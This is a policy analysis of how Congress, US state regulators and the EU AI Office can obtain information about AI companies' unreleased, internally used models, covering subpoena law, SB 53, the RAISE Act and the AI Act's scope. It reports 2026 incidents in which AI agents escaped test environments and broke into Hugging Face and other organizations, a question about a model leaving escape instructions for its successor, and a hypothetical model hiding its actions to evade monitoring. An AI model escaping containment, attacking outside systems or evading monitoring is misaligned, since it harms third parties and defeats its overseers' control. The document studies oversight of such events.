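Congress can already demand documents and testimony from a private company. The Constitution doesn't mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court upheld one in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating why a former attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute corruption, and it subpoenaed his brother, who ran a bank in Ohio. When the brother ignored the subpoenas, the Senate sent an officer to arrest him. The Court ruled that Congress may compel people to supply information because it cannot legislate well without it. The Court presumed that the investigation had a legislative purpose because Congress could pass a law on the subject.

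*Watkins v. United States* (1957) limited Congress's power to compel testimony. John Watkins, a union organizer, told a House committee about his own dealings with the Communist Party but refused to name people who he believed had left it. The Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear what it was investigating, so Watkins could not tell whether its questions were relevant. The Court also said that Congress may not expose people's affairs just for the sake of exposure.

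An AI company would struggle to use this limit. Congress has several AI bills before it, and the logs of a break-in by a company's agents are directly relevant to whether it should regulate testing. The company could more easily resist a demand for an engineer's private messages on unrelated subjects.

A company or executive that defies a subpoena risks contempt of Congress. The full House or Senate can refer the refusal to the Justice Department as a crime, for which an individual can be jailed for up to a year. The department may decline to prosecute, which is a problem for Congress if the administration sides with the company. The Senate can also ask a federal court to order a private company to comply. In theory either house could still arrest someone, as the Senate did in the Daugherty case, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

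Backpage, a classified-advertising website, shows how long enforcing a subpoena can take. A Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed its records in 2015, and its chief executive refused to hand them over. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena in court, and that August a judge ordered him to comply. The subcommittee reported in January 2017 that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime, and Congress changed the law in 2018. The subpoena led to legislation, which no regulator could have passed, but an AI company that held out for a year could train and retire several models before complying.

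### Trade secrets

Companies have no general right to withhold trade secrets from Congress. A committee decides whether to accept a trade-secret objection, and its staff usually negotiate with the company's lawyers. The staff may agree to read a document at the company's office or to let the company remove some details.

Congress can also get trade secrets from a federal regulator that holds them. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies keep companies' secrets from the public but does not authorize them to withhold information from Congress. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), an oil company sued to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee the company's estimates of natural gas reserves. A federal appeals court refused to intervene, presuming that the subcommittee would handle the data responsibly.

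Companies have reason to doubt that presumption. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing or on the floor, so a company could not sue a senator who read its secrets aloud there. Committees can also publish what they obtain. In 1998, the House Commerce Committee posted about 39,000 internal tobacco industry documents online, including many that the companies considered legally privileged.

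### How this differs from overseeing an agency

Congress can use a subpoena to get answers, but it must already know what to ask. Intelligence agencies must keep two congressional committees informed without being asked, and no federal law places a similar duty on AI companies. In a July 2024 letter published by Sen. Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI about its safety commitments and employment practices. One of them, Mark Warner, had a legal right to hear about the CIA's covert operations as chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he could only request answers from OpenAI.

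Congress also has less leverage over a company than over an agency, which needs Congress to renew its funding and some of its powers. In June 2026, seven Republican senators joined nearly all the Democrats to block a long-term extension of a major surveillance power, according to *Republican senators warn surveillance program may lapse after Trump intel pick backlash* (Cappelletti, Jalonick and Tucker, 2026). They objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, as acting head of the intelligence agencies. The power lapsed days later. An AI company has no appropriation for Congress to cut and no powers that expire. Congress could stop agencies from buying its products, but the company would probably keep most of its revenue.

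Party control also matters more when a legislature relies on subpoenas than when agencies have a duty to inform it. The intelligence agencies must inform whole committees, so the minority party hears what the majority hears, whereas subpoenas generally depend on the majority. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority cannot call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena.

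A legislative investigation can end when an election changes which party controls the chamber. In April 1994, Henry Waxman, a Democrat who chaired a House health subcommittee, made the heads of seven tobacco companies testify under oath, and they said they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Republicans won the House that November, and the new committee chairman, whose Virginia district included a large Philip Morris factory, dropped the inquiry. He published the industry's documents four years later, after the politics of tobacco had changed.

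### Letters to the companies, and their replies

Congress has mostly asked AI companies about things that were already public. In August 2025, Hawley demanded records from Meta after Reuters obtained internal rules that had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children. That November, after Anthropic disclosed a Chinese hacking campaign that had used Claude, the House Homeland Security Committee asked the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, to testify about it.

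The break-ins of July 2026 prompted many more requests. The Republican chairman and top Democrat of the House's cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on how its models had got around safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026).

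On 10 August, Casar and other House Democrats wrote to both companies. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reported that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the letter to Anthropic. The members asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests, citing a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests. The letters contained 23 numbered questions, with answers due by 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The members also complained that the companies had not released the logs of what their models did.

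Both companies replied, but neither released the logs. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office shows that OpenAI had pointed to its blog post, a talk at a security conference, and outside assessments by METR and Redwood Research, all of which were already public. Casar called both replies "insufficient" and told Anthropic it had failed to answer most of the questions fully, according to his office, but he had no means of forcing better answers.

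Hawley then asked OpenAI for internal communications, technical details and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions, with a deadline of 1 October. He also accused the company of giving the outside investigators too little help, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI said it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Hawley too began with a letter, although his party controlled the Senate and a subpoena was at least possible.

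These exchanges support the view that Congress needs better access, though they are poor evidence that it would use that access well. The members' 23 questions were easy for anyone to understand, but the logs of a large break-in could run to millions of lines, and the 29 members' offices would need specialists and computers to make sense of them.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses on 3 January 2027. *Subpoena Season Opens January 3* (Jackson, 2026) puts their Senate majority at 56 to 44 and their House seats at 256 or more. Robert Garcia, who is in line to chair the House Oversight Committee, has told the people he plans to question to "lawyer up". Members who could only write letters in August will soon be able to vote for subpoenas.

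Committees may not investigate the AI developers first. In late November, Hendrix and Jackson recorded a rush of promises to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department after Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive. Several Republicans also wanted answers. The questions were about export controls, the President's part in the decision and possible stock trading. These are good reasons for an inquiry, but they have little to do with what an unreleased model can do. Committees have limited staff, and a scandal involving a famous executive will attract more attention than quarterly reports on internal testing.

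### What state regulators pass on

Legislators could rely less on subpoenas if regulators told them more. In California, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may send the Legislature individual reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, companies' cybersecurity and national security. The only reports they must send are two annual ones, one from the office on incidents and one from the attorney general on whistleblowers' reports. Both combine and anonymize the information, and the requirement to send them begins on 1 January 2027.

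The internal-use summaries required by SB 53 are the only regular account of the risks inside these companies, but the law gives California's legislators no clear right to read them. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, and SB 53 doesn't list them among the documents that officials may send to the legislature. A cautious official would probably refuse a legislator's request for them, though the legislator could argue that the list isn't exhaustive, or that the exemption from California's public records law applies only to requests from the public.

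New York's office has more freedom to share what it receives. It may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act doesn't define "governmental entities", but a legislative committee seems to be one. Whatever the office passes on stays exempt from New York's freedom of information law, so a committee could read a summary without opening it to public records requests.

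From 2028, New York's office must also produce an annual report. Besides anonymized information about incidents, it must cover recent developments, any changes to the law the office recommends, and anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, a category that California's reports lack. This last category could include trends from the internal-use summaries, as long as the office leaves out trade secrets and sensitive details.

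The report goes to the governor and eight legislators: the majority and minority leaders of each house and the senior member from each party on two technology committees. The President may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to an almost identical group in Congress. That group receives a secret finding about a particular operation. New York's legislators will receive a summary with the companies' names removed, so if they read that "one developer" lost control of a model, they won't know which developer to call to a hearing.

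Illinois also sends its legislature an anonymized annual report, and from 2028 its legislators will be able to read the redacted audits that companies publish.

Narayan has proposed sharing New York's confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which he argues would require no new legislation. More officials would see the reports, and one of them might notice a pattern that New York had missed. States without an AI law would benefit most. But the plan would do little for legislators unless their own state's officials chose to brief them. Each new recipient would also slightly increase the risk of a leak.

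### Confidentiality in the EU

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, to keep companies' confidential information, including source code, secret. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and the Commission may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The article has no similar provision for the European Parliament.

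The European Commission's implementing regulation on enforcement proceedings also bars it from disclosing case documents that contain business secrets, except where the Act or the rules on a company's access to its own case file allow it. Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it, so a parliamentary inquiry that began several years after an evaluation might find that the evidence had been deleted.

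The Parliament does have ways to press the Commission. Its members can ask questions that the Commission must answer, and it can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though that is not a practical way to obtain a test report. A 2010 agreement between the two institutions set out how the Commission could show confidential documents to selected members, for instance in a secure reading room. The Act also requires the Commission to report to the Parliament by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers.

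The European Parliament has much less power over companies than Congress does. It can set up a committee to investigate breaches of EU law, but it cannot force a private company's executives to attend. In 2024, after Amazon declined invitations to discuss working conditions in its warehouses, the Parliament withdrew the entry badges of Amazon's lobbyists. European legislators therefore depend more on the Commission than American legislators depend on any regulator.

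### Who heard first about the encryption flaws

In 2026, unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and the companies had to decide whom to tell. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed two executive-branch bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

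The administration asked the companies to pause the research. Anthropic reportedly paused in October, and Google and OpenAI in November (Wheatley, 2026, *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*). The public learned of the findings on 2 December, when the NSA urged organizations to upgrade their encryption quickly and said that leading AI companies had disclosed the findings to it (PBS News, 2026, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*).

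Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their models had found the flaws and said they would not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) notes that the companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

None of these accounts mentions a briefing for Congress, so it isn't publicly known whether any legislator heard before the public did. On 17 November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, about AI that finds and exploits software flaws (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). The letter is weak evidence either way, because a senator who had heard about the encryption flaws in secret could not have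 mentioned them in public.

The companies probably had no duty to tell any legislator. The discoveries don't fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the state laws, because they had hurt nobody and no model had deceived its developer. The NSA may have had a duty, since it must keep the intelligence committees informed of its significant activities, but its officials could argue that asking a company to stop its research isn't an intelligence activity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has no comparable duty. If any legislators knew, they probably learned from the NSA rather than the companies.

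This episode is perhaps the best argument for giving legislators their own access. The NSA has an interest in broken encryption because it can use the same flaws to spy. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he also calls the handling of the encryption flaws smart and proactive. He may well be right about that, but a regulator that works in secret needs oversight as much as the companies do, and Congress is the obvious body to provide it.

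The NSA wants AI company researchers who work on code-breaking to hold security clearances, and it wants to see new code-breaking discoveries first, according to Wheatley's summary of a Reuters report. Experts doubt that the plan is practical, partly because the companies employ many foreigners. If it went ahead, some of the companies' research could in effect become a government secret. The intelligence committees would then have a stronger claim to hear about that research, but other members of Congress would find it harder to learn anything about it.

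### Leaks, expertise and the record of the intelligence committees

Critics of legislative access can point to leaks by legislators, but officials and contractors leak too. In 1995, Robert Torricelli, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, publicly linked a paid CIA informant in Guatemala to two killings. He thought the public had a right to know, but the CIA thought he had broken the rules. Edward Snowden, who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, worked for a contractor.

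Unlike most government secrets, company secrets can tempt people to trade on them. Bitcoin lost more than 20% of its value when the encryption story came out, and anyone who had known about it in the summer could have made a lot of money. A 2012 law forbids members of Congress from trading on what they learn in office, but they may still own shares, so a committee that received AI companies' secrets would need a stricter rule.

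Lack of expertise may be the bigger problem. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models for dangerous abilities. Congress closed its scientific advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. The Senate staff who read the CIA's cables needed patience and suspicion, but someone reading a model's logs also needs technical training. Congress could hire a few such people or borrow them from a regulator, but it would compete for them with the companies and every proposed inspectorate.

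The last objection is that Congress has controlled the intelligence agencies poorly even with full clearances. Masnick and Cushing, who write for the technology site Techdirt, complain that Congress "dithers and frets" whenever the surveillance power that lapsed in June comes up for renewal, and that the NSA has abused the power for years. Masnick blames the lapse on Trump's attempt to tie renewal to a voting bill. By both his account and the Associated Press's, Congress let the power expire because of a political fight, not because it had found abuse.

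Clearances can also prevent legislators from disclosing what they know. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Director of National Intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, at least not knowingly. Wyden knew this was false but could not say so, because the program was classified. Three months later, Snowden's documents exposed the bulk collection of phone records. Cleared legislators had known about the program for years, but Congress did not pass a law to end it until 2015, after the public had learned of it. A committee with access to AI companies' secrets would need a lawful way to tell other legislators, and sometimes voters, when a company had misled them.

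## Whether the laws reach internal use and unreleased models

The AI Office may ask for a model's weights only if the AI Act applies to that model. If a company can keep its best model outside the Act by not releasing it, the Office has no power over the model for which a cleared overseer would be most useful. That would make the case for resident inspectors or congressional access much stronger. Pistillo cites METR's estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

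The American state laws expressly cover internal use, but the AI Act has no express provision on it. Pistillo, who analyzes the relevant articles one by one, calls the Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question.

### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is what a company builds around a model to make it useful, such as a chatbot or a coding agent with access to the company's servers. Under Article 2, the Act applies to providers that place systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the same sentence mentions only placing them on the market.

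Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American company that lets its Dublin staff use an internal coding agent has therefore probably put a system into service, since the definition of a system doesn't require outside users. Pistillo describes other ways the Act could cover internal use. It applies to anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority, which could include those Dublin staff. It also applies to foreign companies whose systems produce output that people use in the EU. If an agent in San Francisco ran experiments and colleagues in Paris used the results, the Act might apply.

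However, bringing the system under the Act would achieve little by itself. The Act's heaviest rules for systems cover banned practices and high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and automated AI research is on neither list. Article 55 contains the relevant duties, which are to assess and reduce systemic risk, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to developers of models, so the dispute is about whether a company can place a model on the market without releasing it.

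### Can a company put a model on the market by using it?

The EU AI Act's definitions may treat a model used only inside a company as placed on the market, even though ordinary English would not. Placing on the market means making a model available for the first time on the EU market, which includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even for free. The Commission's general guide to product law interprets commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation regulation includes use in a company's own business. If the same reading applies to the AI Act, a company that supplies a model to its own European staff has placed it on the market. Pistillo sets out this argument but doubts it, because this reading would leave almost no difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

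He finds Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, more persuasive. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. To do much research, a model needs access to code and computers and perhaps permission to start training runs, and once engineers have connected it to those things, it is part of a system. On this argument, nearly every serious internal use of a model would bring it under the Act.

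Recital 97 also states that a company's duties for a model should not apply when it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Supporters of wide coverage could rely heavily on this, since any model good enough to do AI research is likely to count as a systemic-risk model. A company could answer that the "relevant" obligations are those that apply after a model reaches the market.

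The Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that give examples of placing a model on the market. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) reproduces the examples, which include offering a model through an API or an app store. They also include internal use that falls outside the recital's exception, either because something the company offers to outsiders depends on it or because it affects people's rights.

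A model that sorts expense claims is clearly not essential for providing a product, but a model used for AI research might be. For example, a company could not sell next year's chatbot without the model that writes its training code. The company would reply that its customers are using this year's chatbot, which would keep working if the research stopped. Both readings are reasonable. The European Commission could indicate which it prefers by adding an example to the list, but it could not settle the matter. Its *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

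The best argument against coverage is in the articles themselves. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is placed on the market. In a single sentence of Article 2, legislators also included "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models, which looks deliberate. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it, as Pistillo himself points out about a different recital. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by the Chinese legal writer 张颖, concludes that the definitions of model, provider and placing on the market together leave a gap. She argues that the drafters were thinking of finished models.

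A good argument for coverage is that, without it, the Act would still apply to a company's internal use of a narrower, weaker tool but not to its more dangerous internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Pistillo concedes that this result might be consistent with the rest of the Act, which gives developers of general-purpose models lighter duties in some respects than makers of systems.

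The two sides disagree partly about which rule to apply first. Suppose a company connects a new model to its servers and has it do research. If connecting the model counts as placing it on the market, the exclusion in Article 3(63) stops applying that day, because it covers models only before they reach the market. But if doing research keeps the model outside the article's definition of a general-purpose model, the company never has such a model to place on the market.

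Where a model is used may matter more than either argument. Recital 97 depends on putting a system into service, which the Act defines as supplying it for use in the EU. The rule about output used in the EU applies to systems, not models. A company could therefore try to avoid the Act by letting only its staff in the United States use a new model, which would disrupt its work little if most of its researchers are already in California. The case for coverage seems fairly good if staff in the EU use the model, but weak otherwise.

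### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks few companies that use a model to do AI research would qualify. A model that also drafts contracts or answers customers has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also treats "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research and exempts it only until the company puts the resulting model or system into service or on the market.

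The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can involve a full-scale factory. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it, or one they build to learn how neural networks compute. It would not cover work on running the company's training chips more efficiently.

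The analogy has problems, some of which Pistillo raises himself. Scientific projects can be enormous, like the Large Hadron Collider. Their purpose can also change, as when a new training method begins as a scientific question and ends up in every product a company sells. A company's lawyers would probably cite the EU's data protection law instead, under which scientific research broadly includes technological development and privately funded work.

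Even so, a general-purpose model that speeds up commercial development is unlikely to qualify for the Article 2(6) exemption, and Kwon and Casper agree. A company might have a stronger case if it built a special research system around a general model. Article 2(6) refers to systems "or" models, so Pistillo thinks either one might qualify without the other. The company could then argue that Recital 97 doesn't bring a model under the Act when the system containing it is exempt.

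Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo interprets this as covering only the period before any use, inside or outside the company. On this reading, once researchers rely on a system for their work, the company has put it into service and the exemption ends. But companies can argue that only systems are put into service, so a model remains exempt until it is placed on the market. If placing a model on the market means releasing it publicly, they could test an unreleased model for years under the exemption.

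It is also unclear when testing ends and use begins. Anthropic's staff, for example, both used and evaluated snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during training. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone deciding to deploy it. A court would have to decide when use began, and the company would have most of the relevant records.

### Models that a company does plan to release

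The Act is clearer about when duties begin for a model that a company will release than about whether it covers a model that the company never releases. Pistillo warns against confusing the two questions.

Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after it learns that the model will. The threshold is 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so they usually know early that a model will meet the threshold. Freshfields notes that notification may therefore be due before training ends. According to the European Commission, a company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing used, but if the argument fails, the duties apply from when the model met the threshold.

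Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pre-training run, the long early stage of training on huge amounts of data. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release, and they promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

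These duties fit awkwardly with Article 2(8), because they require a company to manage risks during development under a law that does not apply to development. The most sensible way to reconcile them may be reading the law as letting the Commission examine how a company developed a model once the company has released it, or at least planned to. The Commission could then fine a company that skipped risk assessments during training, but perhaps only if the model eventually went on sale.

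A company's duties may therefore depend on whether it plans to release a model. The FAQ describes a duty to notify the AI Office of models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that intends to release a model must notify the Office during training, while one that intends to keep the same model for its own researchers may not have to. If the first company decides not to release the model because it proves dangerous, it could argue that its duties have ended. The Office would still know that the model exists, but the most worrying models would be the easiest to remove from the Act's scope.

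### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of accidents tested these arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Days later, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said its models had entered the systems of three other organizations during tests. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect the same week.

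Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. This seems to conflict with the complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU learned of OpenAI's break-in from a blog post. Perhaps the Commission knew before Parliament did.

OpenAI published a full report on 26 August. 虎嗅网 adds that, according to security experts who investigated, the team noticed unusual communication during tests in May but let training continue. If so, an important mistake happened during development, when a company has its strongest argument that the Act doesn't apply.

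The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August to developers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Constantin reports that the office asked about outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel to discuss losses of control and AI that improves itself.

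Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the investigation, on 14 October. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The panel's experts had warned that many similar incidents might be going unreported.

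Lawyers questioned whether the Commission had the authority to investigate. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models. He thought nobody had foreseen agents escaping from tests when the law was written, and he called it a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

An unnamed Commission official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

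The comparison is a reason for someone to have the power to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the Act gives that power to the Commission. Placing a model on the market means supplying it, and no one supplied a hacking agent to Hugging Face. Effects on the EU market are part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, but Article 2 does not make them a ground for applying the Act to a model. The Commission might point out that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which suggests that the company must have intended it.

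The Commission has a better argument about risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument would be strongest for models the companies had already released, because Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release. Most, but not all, of OpenAI's agents in the break-in were copies of an unreleased research model. If the others used a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could build its case on that model and ask about the research model as part of the same events.

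On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had sent only information requests and was still assessing the companies' replies. It had asked, among other things, whether the break-ins affected any EU-based organizations.

Both companies therefore answered the requests despite the doubts about the Act's reach. A company may prefer answering a letter to starting its relationship with a new regulator in court. It would have more reason to fight a fine or an order to hand over an unreleased model's weights. If the Commission lost the first such case, the companies could become less willing to answer later requests.

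American authorities had fewer problems of this kind, because their general laws apply whether or not a model has been released. On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent both companies legal demands for documents about safety incidents, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

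California's AI law, SB 53, clearly applied to OpenAI's research model, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Because nobody died or was injured, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around the company's controls and had materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU had strong powers, but they might not apply to the model.

### Four frameworks compared

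Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules deal with internal deployment: the AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill for testing by the Department of Energy. They read the texts as these stood in January 2026 and looked for ways that an internal model could escape oversight. Theirs is a study of what the laws require, not of what companies do. They found three gaps, each of which appears in all four frameworks to some degree:

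- unclear scope, so that a company may have no duties for an internal model;
- assessments at fixed moments, although internal models change continuously;
- regulators' dependence on companies to learn which internal models exist.

Kwon and Casper found that the state laws deal with internal use most directly. In California and New York, a company's safety framework must address the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. The company must also review its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs or how much the company relies on its work. A company that used a model lightly but for something dangerous could argue that the review was unnecessary.

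New York's law also has a geographic limit. It covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so a model trained and used only in California might fall outside it. The federal bill's enforcement provisions don't reach internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

New York's new office could probably use its rule-making power to define "extensively". Illinois has since passed its own law. 虎嗅网 notes that developing a model is among the activities that bring a company under the Illinois law, and that California counts the computing used to retrain a model toward its threshold. Both laws can therefore apply to a company before it releases anything, although their main publication duties begin with release. In Illinois, the annual auditor will also be able to question how a company interprets the rules on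 internal use.

The problem of timing is harder to fix with a better definition. A company keeps the version of a model it sells fairly stable, because customers complain when it changes, but it can retrain its internal version every day, give it new tools or let it direct other models. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily in February. By March its abilities may be quite different, though no single change was large enough to count.

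The EU's Code deals with changes to a model better than the state laws do. A company must evaluate a model again when the computing behind it or the tools it can use change enough, and must update its report when the model's abilities change materially. But the company decides what is material. In California and New York, the company sets its own criteria for which modifications require new disclosures, and the internal-use summaries, due about every three months, serve as a backstop.

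Unclear scope also makes the third gap worse. Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator may need to know how much computing power a company used, or what it does with a model, to show that the law applies. But the regulator may be unable to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

### Six months inside one company

A hypothetical example shows what each authority would learn. A large AI company in San Francisco trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, above both the EU and the state thresholds. It already sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code of Practice. From January to June 2028, when all three state laws will be fully in force, its researchers use the new model to design experiments, write training code and run tests. A few of them work in Dublin and New York. In April, during ordinary work, the model hides its actions to evade the company's monitoring,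 and the company concludes that this materially increased catastrophic risk. Nobody is hurt. The company retires the model in July and releases its successor in September.

The table compares what the authorities would receive with what the law entitles cleared overseers to learn about a comparable secret program at an American intelligence agency. The AI Office has two columns because what it would receive depends on whether internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

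| Event | AI Office, if internal use doesn't count | AI Office, if it does | State offices | Cleared overseers of a secret program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027: training starts | Nothing, unless the company plans to release the model | Notification within two weeks of knowing it will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing about this model | Notice of significant planned activities, and of a new compartment before it opens |
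| January 2028: internal use starts | Nothing | A detailed report on the model | Nothing yet | Records on request; an inspector general can visit and question staff |
| January to June: the model keeps changing | Nothing | An updated report, if the company considers the changes material | A summary of internal-use risks about every three months | A briefing at least twice a year |
| April: the model evades monitoring | Nothing | A report only if this counts as a serious incident | A report within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California | A report of any significant failure |
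| September: the successor goes on sale | A report on the successor | A report on the successor | The release report that the company publishes | Nothing further |

The AI Office might find hints of an internal model even if the Act didn't cover it. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the reports that companies submit through a secure platform, including a Model Report for each model under the Code. In the report on a model already on sale, the company must describe in general terms how it plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. If that description mentioned an unfamiliar AI research assistant, an official might ask about it.

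If the company planned to sell the successor in Europe, it would also have to notify the Office of the successor during training. The Office might therefore hear of the successor before the company retired the model that was helping to build it. The Office would learn little from either document about what the research model could do or what happened in April.

State officials would receive more information. By July they would probably have two summaries and an incident report, but the summaries might cover little and the incident report could be short. Illinois would later receive a redacted audit report, which might discuss how the company handled the model, but the company would probably have retired the model by then.

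If Congress passed the federal bill, the Department of Energy could ask for the research model's code and weights, provided it knew the model existed.

The overseers of the secret program might not receive everything listed in their column either, as the Senate found with CIA detention. But an agency could not avoid its duties by keeping the program internal, since secret programs normally are. The AI company, however, could move from one EU column to the other by denying its Dublin researchers access to the model.

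## Whether a regulator can find out what it has not been told

Even a law that clearly covered internal models would be hard to enforce against a model the regulator had never heard of, because the regulator has to know what information to request and which model to evaluate. People who think access powers are enough assume that a regulator will usually know when to use them, but those who want inspectors inside the companies, or a legislature with its own access, mostly doubt it.

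### The argument that oversight is circular

Regulators normally establish that the law covers what a company is doing, then demand information, judge whether the company complied and punish it if it didn't. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment stops regulators at the first step. Regulators need certain facts to show that the law applies, such as how much computing power went into a model, but they may have no right to demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

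A regulator can learn some things about a model on sale whatever its developer chooses to disclose, because customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. The regulator has none of these sources for a model that never leaves the company.

A regulator can ask about a company's models without already knowing which ones exist, which makes part of the problem easier. Only a handful of well-known companies train the most capable models. The regulator could ask each of them to list every model it has trained above a certain size, released or not, and to say what its staff use each one for.

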